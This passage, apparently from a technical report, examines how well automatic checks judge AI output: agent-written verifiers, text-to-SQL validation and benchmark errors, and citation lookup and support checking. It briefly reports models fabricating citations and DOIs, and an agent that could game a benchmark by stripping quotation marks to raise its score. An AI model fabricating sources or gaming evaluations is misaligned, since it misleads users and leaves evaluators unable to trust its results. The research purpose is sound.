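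GPT-6 Astra had the best combined score, but all 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Averaged over the models, the checks accepted 79.2% of valid solutions for tool calls, 40.2% for code repairs and 27.7% for changes of state. The harness also matters, since Claude Opus 4.8 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the common harness. Its result in Claude Code was the best of all 36 combinations of model and harness.

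In the records of nine models, 88 to 96% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every case for their task, valid or not. These checks also make a model look better at rejecting invalid solutions than it is. On tasks that involve changing a state, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the attacks, but it also accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

In one banking task, an agent had to apply for a credit card for a customer and record why an account was closed. GPT-6 Astra wrote a check with a list of permitted tools, but the list omitted a harmless query that looks up the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions in the hidden set used that query, so the check rejected them all. In a shop task, another check identified office items by keyword but omitted headphones, and it also rejected all nine valid solutions.

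The agents' own tests of their checks could not have exposed these mistakes. The researchers examined 16 faulty checks by GPT-6 Astra. For eight, the agent had tested the check only on solutions that met the unnecessary condition it imposed. For the other eight, the agent had never seen the check accept a complete solution, and it admitted this in its final message. The researchers chose these cases because they had failed, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

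More reasoning did not solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra's overall score barely changed between low and high effort, but at high effort it often used up its allowance of 20 program runs before it finished testing. In the common harness, it used all 20 runs before writing any version of the check on 30 of 32 simulated customer-service tasks at high effort, and on none at low effort. A harness could prevent this by reserving some runs for the finished check.

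### Trying a check on known answers

A developer can find many of these faults by trying a new check on a known right answer, a different right answer and a wrong one. The table shows the results of doing this with four checks for the median function. The first right answer sorts the list and averages the two middle values when the length is even. The second calls Python's `statistics.median`. The wrong answer is the faulty function from the earlier example.

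| Check | Sorting function | Library function | Faulty function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] | reject | reject | accept |
| Expects 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and requires a call to `sorted` | accept | reject | reject |
| Expects 2 for [3, 1, 2] | accept | accept | accept |
| Expects 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] | accept | accept | reject |

Only the last check gives the right result for all three functions. A known right answer reveals the wrong expected value, the library function reveals the unnecessary requirement, and the faulty function reveals the missing case.

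Checking generated tests against a reference solution finds the most faults, because the tests tend to be either usable or hopeless. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, discarding every suite that rejected the reference solution cut the rate at which suites rejected other correct programs from at least 58% to about 5% or less, but only 20 to 39% of the Qwen models' suites passed. Where a reference solution exists, it is therefore better to use it to correct the tests' expected values than to discard the suites.

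Another correct program used to check a test suite should differ from the first as much as possible. The programs in that experiment came from Qwen models, as did many of the suites. When the researchers used correct programs from other model families, the false rejection rate of the surviving suites from the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 1.0% to 6.4%. After repair, a Mistral model's suites rejected 16.1% of these programs. Some suites had evidently tested for incidental features of one way of writing the program.

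The trial with a wrong answer is needed to catch checks that accept everything, since these pass the other two trials. A quarter of the Mistral model's surviving test suites accepted every program. For a bug fix, the buggy code can serve as the wrong answer.

Reviewing a check by reading it is a weaker safeguard, particularly if the check is a list of acceptable answers. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* planted errors in lists of synonyms and found that Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter model found 38% of the missing words, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions to each list that was already complete. An invented requirement in a test suite should be easier to spot than a missing one, because a reviewer can see it in the code.

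Even published checks written by people need these trials. *VerifierBench* started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because their checkers or answer keys were faulty. In 35 of those, all from Terminal-Bench, the checker counted skipped tests as passes. Another checker treated a browser that failed to start as evidence that a page was safe, and another gave different results for the same solution. Three SWE-bench Verified tasks gave full credit when the report contained no test results, another case of the vacuity that Bhardwaj and colleagues found in their own gates.

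To find such faults, the researchers ran each checker on all its cases more than once and investigated every unexpected verdict. They also used mutation testing, in which they removed or altered one condition in the checker at a time and required at least one verdict to change. For the median function, deleting the test on [1, 2, 3, 4] should cause the checker to accept the faulty function. If no verdict changes, either the condition is redundant or none of the cases tests it.

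Often there is no known right answer, because producing one is the task. A developer may still have an old version that works for most inputs, a slow but simple program, or an example worked out by hand. A single example is much weaker evidence than a full solution, but it can reveal that a test rejects everything. If there is nothing to compare with, a rejection may mean that the test is wrong, so a harness should record the failed test and let the generator dispute it.

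## How far can database queries be checked automatically?

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from tables. The database is a useful critic because it either runs the query or reports an error. But this shows only whether the query is valid, and a valid query can answer a different question from the one the user asked. Users rarely have tests to run either, because they don't already know the answer.

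### One query and five checks

Suppose a shop wants to list the customers who have never ordered anything. The `customers` table contains Ana, Ben and Cleo, with ids 1, 2 and 3. The `orders` table contains one order from Ana, one from Cleo, and one from a guest without an account. For the guest's order, `customer_id` is NULL, which is how SQL marks a missing value. The generator writes:

```
SELECT name FROM customers
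WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders);
```

Ben has never ordered, but the query returns no rows. To include Ben, the database would have to establish that 2 is not in the list 1, 3, NULL. SQL treats a comparison with NULL as unknown, since the missing value might be 2. The whole condition is then unknown, and `WHERE` keeps only the rows for which it is true. A single guest order therefore empties the list. A correct query looks for a matching order for each customer:

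```
SELECT name FROM customers c
WHERE NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT 1 FROM orders o WHERE o.customer_id = c.id);
```

A harness can apply five kinds of check, roughly in order of strength:

| Check | What it rules out | Result for the `NOT IN` query |
|---|---|---|
| The query parses | Misspelt keywords, missing or misplaced clauses | Passes |
| Names exist and types fit | Invented tables and columns, a sum over text | Passes |
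| The query runs | Division by zero, queries that take too long | Passes |
| The result looks plausible | Results that are empty, all zeros or all NULLs | Fails |
| The result is right on a database with a known answer | Any fault that changes the result on that data | Fails only if the data include a NULL |

Databases can usually parse a query and look up its names without running it, with the `EXPLAIN` command. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) uses this command first, so that an invalid query never reaches the data. Databases differ in what they treat as an error. Gong, Lei and colleagues point out in *SQLens* (2025) that SQLite accepts the condition `id = (SELECT ...)` even if the inner query returns several rows, and compares `id` only with the first. PostgreSQL stops with an error in that case.

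The plausibility check catches the fault here, but it would also flag a correct empty list if every customer had ordered something. The last check would pass the faulty query on a test database without a guest order, because both queries would return Ben. A developer can also write a rule that flags `NOT IN` on any column that allows NULLs. The rule works regardless of the data, but it covers only this fault.

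### Rejecting invalid queries during generation

Early text-to-SQL models often wrote queries that did not run, so researchers built the weaker checks into generation. A language model writes a query one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and beam search keeps several unfinished versions of it. Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding*, ran each version as soon as it could be executed and dropped any that caused an error or returned nothing. For example, `opponent > 'Haugar'` fails because it applies a numerical comparison to text, and `opponent = 'UEFA'` runs but finds no rows.

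The researchers tested the method on WikiSQL, a set of simple questions about single Wikipedia tables. With five versions kept at each step, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 83.8% for the Coarse2Fine model and from 71.9% to 78.3% for the Pointer-SQL model. Dropping empty results is only safe if every question has a non-empty answer, an assumption the researchers state. On the shop's database, the method would have dropped the faulty query, but if all the customers had ordered something, it would have dropped the correct one too.

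In *PICARD*, Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021) checked each token as the model proposed it, without executing the query. PICARD parses the unfinished query and gives a score of minus infinity to any continuation that breaks the grammar or uses a name missing from the database. In one example, PICARD blocked a model from selecting `cell_phone` from a table whose column was called `cell_number`. Its strictest mode also requires the query to include the table each column belongs to.

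The main test was Spider, a benchmark whose questions cover many databases. For T5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, the share of queries that failed to run fell from 12% to 2%. Accuracy on the hidden test set rose from 70.1% to 75.1%, and the average time per question increased from 2.5 to 3.1 seconds. Checking only finished queries helped much less, because by then the search had often discarded the valid versions.

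These checks now take very little time. In *GRID* (2026), every query parses and uses only names that exist, and the checking adds between 0.15% and 1.5% to the time per token.

### Most wrong queries run without error

Parsing and execution checks catch more errors when more of the wrong queries fail to run. Gong and colleagues counted these failures for several systems built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the Spider benchmark and the harder BIRD. They treated a query as right if it returned the same result as the benchmark's reference query.

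| System | Benchmark | Wrong queries | Wrong queries that ran | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | BIRD | 684 | 589 | 86% |
| DIN-SQL | BIRD | 989 | 835 | 84% |
| MAC-SQL | BIRD | 631 | 601 | 95% |
| CHESS | BIRD | 497 | 490 | 99% |
| Simple prompt | Spider | 216 | 209 | 97% |
| DIN-SQL | Spider | 245 | 227 | 93% |
| MAC-SQL | Spider | 218 | 208 | 95% |

The last column gives the false acceptance rate of a check that only runs the query. The check accepts every correct query, but it also accepts nearly every wrong one, so a pass is weak evidence. Of the 1,534 queries CHESS wrote for BIRD, 67.6% were correct, compared with 67.9% of those that ran. Repairing all seven queries that failed to run would raise its accuracy only to 68.1%. The same repair could raise the accuracy of DIN-SQL, the weakest system on BIRD, from 35.5% to 45.6%. On BIRD, the more accurate the system, the smaller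 the share of its mistakes that an execution check could find.

Later work fits this pattern. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a system for Oracle databases that gives the model the current table and column names, then checks that it used them correctly. This removed an estimated 98.7% of the failures caused by invented names. 13 queries still failed to run, and 174 ran but returned the wrong result. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Most errors that stopped a query were timeouts. Sending the error message back to the model fixed nearly all the others, but did not help when a query ran and returned the wrong data.

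Many of these faults are small. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) classified 288 queries that ran but did not answer the question. Of these, 129 had a wrong filter, 44 joined tables incorrectly, and 31 used the wrong aggregate, such as a sum instead of an average. A query with a wrong filter still returns rows of the expected kind, so neither the database nor a quick look at the result reveals the mistake.

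### Checking the result and the wording

Gong and colleagues also measured the plausibility check, which flags a query if its result is empty or has a column containing only zeros or only NULLs. On BIRD, at least 98% of the queries it flagged were wrong, but it found only 7 to 37% of the wrong queries that ran. On Spider, 26 to 41% of the flagged queries were right, partly because Spider is easier, so there were more right queries to flag by mistake. A harness can therefore use an empty result as a reason to look again, but shouldn't reject the query automatically.

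Tian and Zhang's program compares the query with the words of the question, using ten types of rule. For example, if the question contains "unique", the query must use `DISTINCT` or `GROUP BY`, and if it contains "top 3", the query must sort the rows and limit their number. The program returns any violation to the generator, which has up to five attempts to fix it. Tian and Zhang chose rules that rarely reject a correct query, and 99.4% of BIRD's reference queries satisfied all the rules that applied.

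Passing the rules is much weaker evidence that a query is right than breaking them is that it is wrong. For a question about the largest value, `LIMIT 1` is enough to pass, although it returns only one row when several are tied. *SALUS* (2026), an audit of BIRD, found this mistake in a reference query that should have listed every matching account. None of the ten rules covers words such as "without" or "never", so the `NOT IN` query would also pass.

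### Evidence from the database and a model's critique

Tian and Zhang also replaced their rules with a model that judged each query. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-4o answered correctly, including on Mini-Dev, a 500-question selection from BIRD:

| Check after the first draft | BIRD | Mini-Dev | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, execution and rules | 65.1 | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| None | 61.8 | 60.8 | 77.0 |
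| Model as critic | 59.1 | 53.8 | 76.9 |

The model critic did worse than no critic on all three, though the difference on Spider was negligible. It probably rejected correct queries, which the generator then broke. The comparison can't separate the effect of running the query from the effect of the rules, because the version without checks omits both.

Gong and colleagues found a similar weakness in unaided self-correction. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed its own queries for BIRD without any information about errors, it fixed 22 wrong queries and broke 21 correct ones. When it had reports from automatic checks, which flagged problems such as a filter that matches no rows or a join between unrelated columns, it fixed 66 and broke 16. Some of those reports came from a model, so this doesn't test database evidence alone either. When asked only whether each query was right, the model identified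 about 10% of the wrong ones.

*VCoT-SQL* (2026) found that a validator trained for the task improved every generator in the study, while an untrained model used as validator gave unstable results and often lowered accuracy. One untrained model, DeepSeek-Coder, tended to rewrite queries from scratch instead of correcting them. In *MARS-SQL* (2025), separate agents choose the relevant tables, write candidate queries and select one. The system scored 77.8% on BIRD when a trained validator made the selection, compared with 72.9% when it chose the most common result.

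*ACTS-SQL* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to isolate the effect of executing queries. Its critic can run queries, inspect the values in a column, list possible readings of an ambiguous question, and return to an earlier version if a correction fails. It was tested on BIRD-CRITIC, a collection of faulty queries reported by real users. On the PostgreSQL problems in BIRD-CRITIC's multi-database set, the full system solved 58.7%. Without access to the data it solved 39.8%, about the same as GPT-5 alone (39.1%). The planning and the model's critique seem to have added little without evidence from the data.

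Removing that access prevented both running a candidate query and seeing how the database stores its values. Tian and Zhang give an example of why seeing the stored values can matter a lot. A user asks about customers in California, but the database stores the state as "CA". A filter for "California" runs but returns no customers, and rereading the query would not reveal why. When their agent could no longer look at sample rows before writing a query, accuracy on BIRD fell by three points.

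Huang, Song and their team also tested the critic on real requests to a log-analysis service at ByteDance. GPT-5 answered 36.8% of them correctly on its own, 47.4% with a simpler model critic and 53.6% with the full system. The average time rose from 6 seconds to 27 and then 219. DeepSeek-R1 gained only about one percentage point from the full system, so the benefit depends heavily on the model that uses the evidence.

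A harness can let database results override the model critic's score. *EvoSQL* (2026) gives a query −1 if it fails to run and 0 if it returns nothing, regardless of the critic's score, which is used only for queries that return results. This prevents a persuasive but invalid query from winning. The model still has to choose among candidates that all run, and the database can't help with that choice.

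### Comparing queries on many databases

When a reference query exists, a program can run it and the new query on the same data and compare the results. Two different queries may agree by luck on one database, and no algorithm can decide in general whether they would agree on all of them. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, therefore proposed test-suite accuracy, which compares them on a chosen set $S$ of databases. If $q(w)$ is the result of query $q$ on database $w$, and $g$ is the reference query, then

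$$q \text{ counts as correct} \iff q(w) = g(w) \text{ for every } w \in S$$

To choose the databases, they first make small changes to the reference query. If it selects people with `age >= 34`, the altered versions might use `age > 34` or `age >= 33`, or drop the condition. A database can distinguish `>=` from `>` only if it includes someone aged exactly 34. The program then generates random databases that include values from the reference query and values close to them, and keeps a database only if it distinguishes the reference query from an altered version that the earlier databases missed.

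Each of Spider's reference queries had 94 altered versions on average. Testing on a single database failed to expose 5% of these, while testing on 1,000 random databases missed less than 1%. T5-3B with PICARD scored 79.3% on Spider's development set when its queries were checked on one database per question, but 71.9% with the stricter test suite, so about one in eleven of its apparently correct queries had matched by luck.

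The method would probably still miss the fault in the `NOT IN` query. Zhong and colleagues describe filling columns with random numbers and strings, but do not mention NULLs. If a column refers to another table, as `customer_id` does, the program draws its values from that table. Every order would then belong to a customer, and both queries would return the same names on every generated database.

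In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in BIRD. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and a query that sorts them alphabetically puts "11:00" before "2:00", so it can pick the wrong driver. No lap in the original data exposed this error, so the researchers added one of just over eleven minutes. They had to add rows for 6 of the 100 questions they corrected or confirmed.

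A generator and a critic can also produce the test data. In *SynSQL* (2026), a model creates test databases and a critic checks that they fit the question, follow the database's rules and contain varied data. With Qwen3 8B, the critic raised the success rate from 67.9% to 73.6%.

A live question has no reference query. A harness could still have two models write queries independently, run both on varied data, and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one query is wrong or the question is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may have made the same mistake, such as misusing `NOT IN`.

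### Wrong reference answers

The strongest check in the list depends on a known answer, and in the main benchmarks that answer is often wrong. Jin, Zhu and colleagues had an o3-based agent investigate each reference query by running further queries. Experts then reviewed every problem the agent reported and looked for similar ones. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark based on large company databases, they found errors in 76 of the 121 questions with published reference queries (62.8%).

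These figures include ambiguous questions as well as wrong SQL. The most common cause was misunderstanding the data, such as ignoring a column that distinguishes schools from school districts. Estimates also vary with the dataset and the standard used. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* reports faulty reference queries for 17.5% of its 508 questions.

The errors affect agents' scores enough to change which one looks best. Jin, Zhu and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and ran 16 agents on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. Several of CHESS's queries had originally been marked wrong because the reference query wrongly counted duplicates and CHESS did not. A sample of 100 questions is too small to settle the ranking.

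*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) reports that an agent called QUVI, using Gemini 3 Pro, had reached 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow by February 2026. This doesn't directly contradict the audit, because the audit used the August 2025 reference answers, which the maintainers revised that October. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), the maintainers have also found that many tasks have several valid answers with different results. They continue to update the evaluation.

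Seven of the 121 audited questions also had an unstated requirement that agents remove quotation marks from the output. An agent developed against that benchmark could learn to remove them, which would raise its score without making its answers more useful.

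## How far can citations be checked automatically?

A citation can be wrong even when the cited work is real, because the work may contain nothing that backs the claim. A program can look the work up in a catalogue to confirm that it exists and that the author, title and date match. A full check also has to establish whether the text supports the claim and whether the claim represents the work fairly. The first takes a judgement about meaning, usually by a model that receives the passage, and the second takes wider reading.

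### One sentence, four checks

Song's *Cross-Context Review*, for example, credited Tsui with figures missing from Tsui's study. According to Song, Tsui found that models' blind spot for their own errors averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models and rose with task complexity, from 45.2% on simple arithmetic to 79.2% on multi-step reasoning.

| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Look it up in a catalogue | Passes |
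| Do the details match? | Compare author and year with the record | Passes |
| Does the text support the claim? | Compare each part of the sentence with the paper | The average passes, the rise fails |
| Is the claim fair to the work? | Read the rest of the paper | Doubtful |

The critic has to split the sentence before it checks the text, because half of it is right.

A program could have caught the error by searching Tsui's paper for "45.2" and "79.2". But such a crude check would reject a correct claim of "94.8%", because Tsui reports accuracy in decimals such as 0.948.

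The last row is doubtful because Song's sentence leaves out that Tsui ran all 14 models without reasoning, switching it off in the four that had a reasoning mode. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. Song tested Claude Opus 4.6, so a reader could easily assume that the 64.5% applied to that model too.

### Looking up the work

The weakest lookup tests only whether a link opens. Many articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 citations it gave for mental health topics. It supplied DOIs for 33 of the invented works, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A critic would catch these 21 by comparing the cited title with the linked article's title, but not by checking only that the link opens.

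*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that compares every field of a reference. One model extracts the title, authors, link, venue and year. The harness looks for the work among references it has already verified, then on the web, and finally in scholarly sources such as Google Scholar. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compares the fields with what the search found. The title must match strictly, but the rules allow variations in authors' names and differences between a preprint and its published version.

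The team tested this checker and several others on 2,889 genuine references and 467 fake ones from real manuscripts and scholarly records. These error rates follow from their counts:

| Checker | Genuine references rejected | Fake references accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| GPTZero (a commercial tool) | 47.0% | 27.6% |
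| GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.6% | 82.2% |

Only the system with an enforced lookup did well in both columns. But the rates seem to depend heavily on the test set. On a second set, where the researchers made the fakes by altering real entries, GPT-5.2 rejected none of the 3,586 genuine references, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 94% of them. Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as strongly consistent, which is hard to reconcile with these two models' results.

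Studies also define fake citations differently. CiteAudit counts a citation as fake if it names a real paper but gives the wrong authors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats a wrong year or venue as an error in a real citation, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. Of the seven faulty entries in the reference list of *Cross-Context Review*, three had invented co-authors and four had wrong initials. Depending on the definition, all seven, only three or none of these entries could count as fake.

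### Genuine references that look fake

A lookup can confirm that a work exists, but a failed lookup doesn't prove that the work is made up, because the catalogue may not cover old books, theses, reports or workshop papers. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the automatic lookup matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish nonexistent works from works outside its sources. The researchers therefore had a model with web search review the 31,980 citations that the lookup had labelled fabricated or unverifiable. They accepted the lookup's "real" verdicts without review, which also proved unreliable on this data.

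How a study counts citations that cannot be assessed can change its result a lot. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* examined 500 answers about orthodontics from five models. It found hallucinations in 371 answers, or 449 if citations that could not be assessed were counted as hallucinations. The lookup was more dependable for citations with a DOI. The researchers manually checked all 143 DOIs in the answers that had no verified citations, and none was registered.

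A citation checker should therefore have a third verdict for citations it can't check. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, uses "error" when a paywall, captcha or dead page prevents the check. The harness can then send the citation to a person instead of telling the generator to replace a good source.

A dead link can be evidence that a model made up the URL. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched for archived copies of dead links cited by five models. They found copies for at most 6.5% of any model's dead links, so most of those pages had probably never existed. Checking a page that does open can also go wrong, because the text may have changed since the generator read it. A harness can avoid this by saving the text when it retrieves the page.

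Even a low false rejection rate causes a lot of work when fakes are rare. Suppose one reference in 1,000 is fake and a checker has CiteAudit's error rates. Out of 100,000 references, it would flag about 95 of the 100 fakes and about 5,150 genuine references, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct.

### Invented references in published papers

Audits of published papers show the same need for human review. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, started with 464 suspicious references. Conservative manual checks left 30 that were clearly invented, in 14 papers. One of these references had a real title and venue, but none of the listed authors had written the paper. At the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of clearly invented references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

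*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three major language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that doesn't exist. Half of these were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that sells a detection tool, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. The scan found 100 invented citations in 53 papers, about 1% of the total, and GPTZero's own staff confirmed each one. The true number may well be higher, since GPTZero's tool missed over a quarter of the fakes in Shi and colleagues' test. Three to five reviewers had read each paper, so expert reviewers evidently miss some invented references when they don't look them up.

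### Does the passage support the claim?

ALCE, a 2023 benchmark from Princeton, helped establish automatic tests of whether citations support the text that cites them. It uses a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Citation recall measures whether the passages cited for a sentence together support it, and citation precision measures whether each passage contributes to that support. On a set of open-ended questions, about half of the output from even the best systems of the time lacked complete support.

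SAFE, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, checks whether claims are true rather than whether their citations support them, so a true claim with an irrelevant citation would pass SAFE but fail ALCE. It splits an answer into individual facts and has a model search Google for evidence on each. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts, and the researchers judged SAFE correct in 76 of the 100 disagreements they reviewed.

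Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup to test whether the sources listed in models' medical answers support the statements in them. They took 1,200 pages from the Mayo Clinic, the medical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum, and had GPT-4 write a question about each. Five models answered the questions and listed sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared every statement with every source in the same answer. A statement counted as supported if any one of those sources backed it, even if the model had meant that source for a different statement, so the test was fairly lenient.

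| Model | Links that opened | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Web search almost eliminated dead links but still left three in ten statements unsupported. These models date from early 2024, so the table is more useful for showing the gap between the first column and the others than for judging current systems.

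To validate the critic, three doctors judged 284 pairs of statement and source. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time. The doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors 81 to 88% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. In a separate sample of 110 statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported, the doctors confirmed 105. This suggests that its rejections were reliable, but it doesn't measure how many unsupported statements GPT-4 missed.

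### Both error rates

Overall agreement can hide very different mistakes. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested five support checkers on 208 scientific claims with human labels:

| Checker | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 10% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 8% |
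| GPT-4o | 54% | 8% |
| RAGAS | 70% | 4% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 75% | 3% |

The three checkers that give scores were about equally good at separating supported from unsupported claims. They differed mainly in how much support they required. On the same answers from research agents, the share of citations that the five checkers marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same checker in the same way.

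The error rates in the table don't apply to those answers either. At those rates, DeBERTa-NLI would have flagged at least 75% of the citations, regardless of how many were supported. The agents' sentences were probably closer in wording to their sources than the test claims were.

The checkers also flagged different citations. On 300 cited sentences, 60 to 80% of the citations that one checker flagged passed another. Some false rejections occur simply because the harness gives the checker only the beginning of a long source, which can inflate the share of citations marked unsupported severalfold.

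In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on 624 claim-source pairs from one long report, after planting errors in about 60% of the claims. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum but cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The source is on topic but contradicts the claim, so a critic that checks only for relevance would accept it.

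The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations, such as understated figures, and nearly all reversed claims. Their more serious fault was that they also rejected supported claims, 18% of them for GPT-5.4-mini and 47% for GPT-OSS-120B. Judging by the reported scores, GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of unsupported claims and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%. People reviewed all the labels, but six models had proposed them first, including two of those tested.

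Critics are less reliable at identifying what is wrong with a citation, which a revision loop depends on, than at detecting that something is wrong. *GANDR* (2026) compared a model's audit of legal answers with 131 human labels. The model flagged 87.5% of the claims that people had faulted, and 80% of its flags were right. But when choosing among four verdicts, it agreed with the human label only 45.8% of the time. For example, it confused partial support with a wrong citation, which might lead the generator to replace a good source when it only needed to weaken the claim.

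Most of these checks also depend on how a model splits the answer into claims, and they miss any claim the model drops. The people who labelled GANDR's output saw only the claims the tool had extracted, so the 87.5% is an upper limit. In SourceCheckup, a doctor compared 330 extracted statements with the original answers and found six more that GPT-4 had left out.

### Choosing a threshold from known mistakes

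If a checker gives scores, a developer can choose the threshold to catch a target share of unsupported citations. Goo and colleagues use a method called split conformal prediction. It starts with $n$ citations that people have labelled as unsupported. The checker scores each one, and the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share $1-\alpha$ of unsupported citations, it sets the threshold at

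$$\tau = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest score, and flags every citation that scores $\tau$ or less.

With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, $k$ is 90. Suppose a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the 99. Ignoring ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds for any distribution of scores. A poor checker flags more supported citations, but the 90% chance stays the same.

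The condition about the population is hard to meet. For unsupported examples, the team first used mismatched passages from the same paper, which are easy to reject. A threshold that caught 90% of these caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in the human-labelled scientific set, where the passages were on the right topic. Recalibrating on harder examples restores the guarantee but sends more citations for review. A developer therefore needs labelled mistakes from the agent that the checker will judge.

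### What the lookup contributes

A critic that judges from memory can't distinguish an invented paper from a real one published after its training. It can recognise older works only if they appeared often enough in its training data, as in the experiments on producing and recognising invented facts. CiteAudit's result suggests that looking references up helps a great deal, since it made far fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro even with Gemini 3 Flash as its final judge.

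That comparison doesn't cleanly test retrieval against memory, because CiteAudit also has its own extraction step and matching rules. Shi and colleagues found that commercial models did not reliably search even when instructed to, and that the source of their evidence was often unclear. Some of the baseline verdicts may therefore have involved a search and others not. This is a reason for harness designers to have ordinary code run the lookup instead of letting the model decide whether to search.

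Access to search doesn't guarantee that a critic finds the right evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to predict which of six ratings each claim had received, from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (Stanford, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*). They did poorly even with reasoning and web search, and better with evidence that the researchers had selected. The test is demanding because a model can recognise that a claim is false and still choose the wrong degree of falsehood.

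Checking a citation should be easier than this kind of fact-checking, because the claim already names its source. The harness can fetch the cited work and give the critic the relevant text. The critic only has to compare the claim with that text, so its verdict depends much less on memorized facts.

### Representing the work fairly

A claim can match a passage and still misrepresent the paper. For example, Tsui calls 64.5% the "average failure rate" in the introduction. A critic that saw only that passage would accept the claim that models failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors. To reject that claim, the critic would also need the formula later in the paper, which defines the figure as a relative drop in accuracy.

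*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, adds the question of whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose, which depends on the study's design, age and participants. A trial in adults may support a sentence about a drug's effect, but a parent asking about a child needs to know that the participants were adults.

A support checker is not designed to make these judgements. Goo and colleagues compared its verdicts with the yes-or-no conclusions of medical studies and found that agreement was almost exactly at chance. They leave selective citation and contradictory evidence to future work.

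Giving the critic the whole paper would help with missing definitions and qualifications, such as the kind of models Tsui tested. But the critic would have to search the literature to learn that five other studies found the opposite.

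## When is a check worth its cost?

A check costs money to build and more each time it runs. In return, the harness can use a generator that is often wrong, because the check lets it discard wrong answers. Whether this is cheaper than paying for a better generator depends on how often the weaker one is right, how many tasks share the check, and how much harm a wrong answer does.

### The cost of a right answer

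Suppose the check is sound and complete, and the harness resamples until an answer passes. Let $g$ be the cost of an attempt, $v$ the cost of running the check once, and $p$ the generator's accuracy. A right answer takes $1/p$ attempts on average, and the harness checks each one, so

$$\text{cost per right answer} = \frac{g+v}{p}$$

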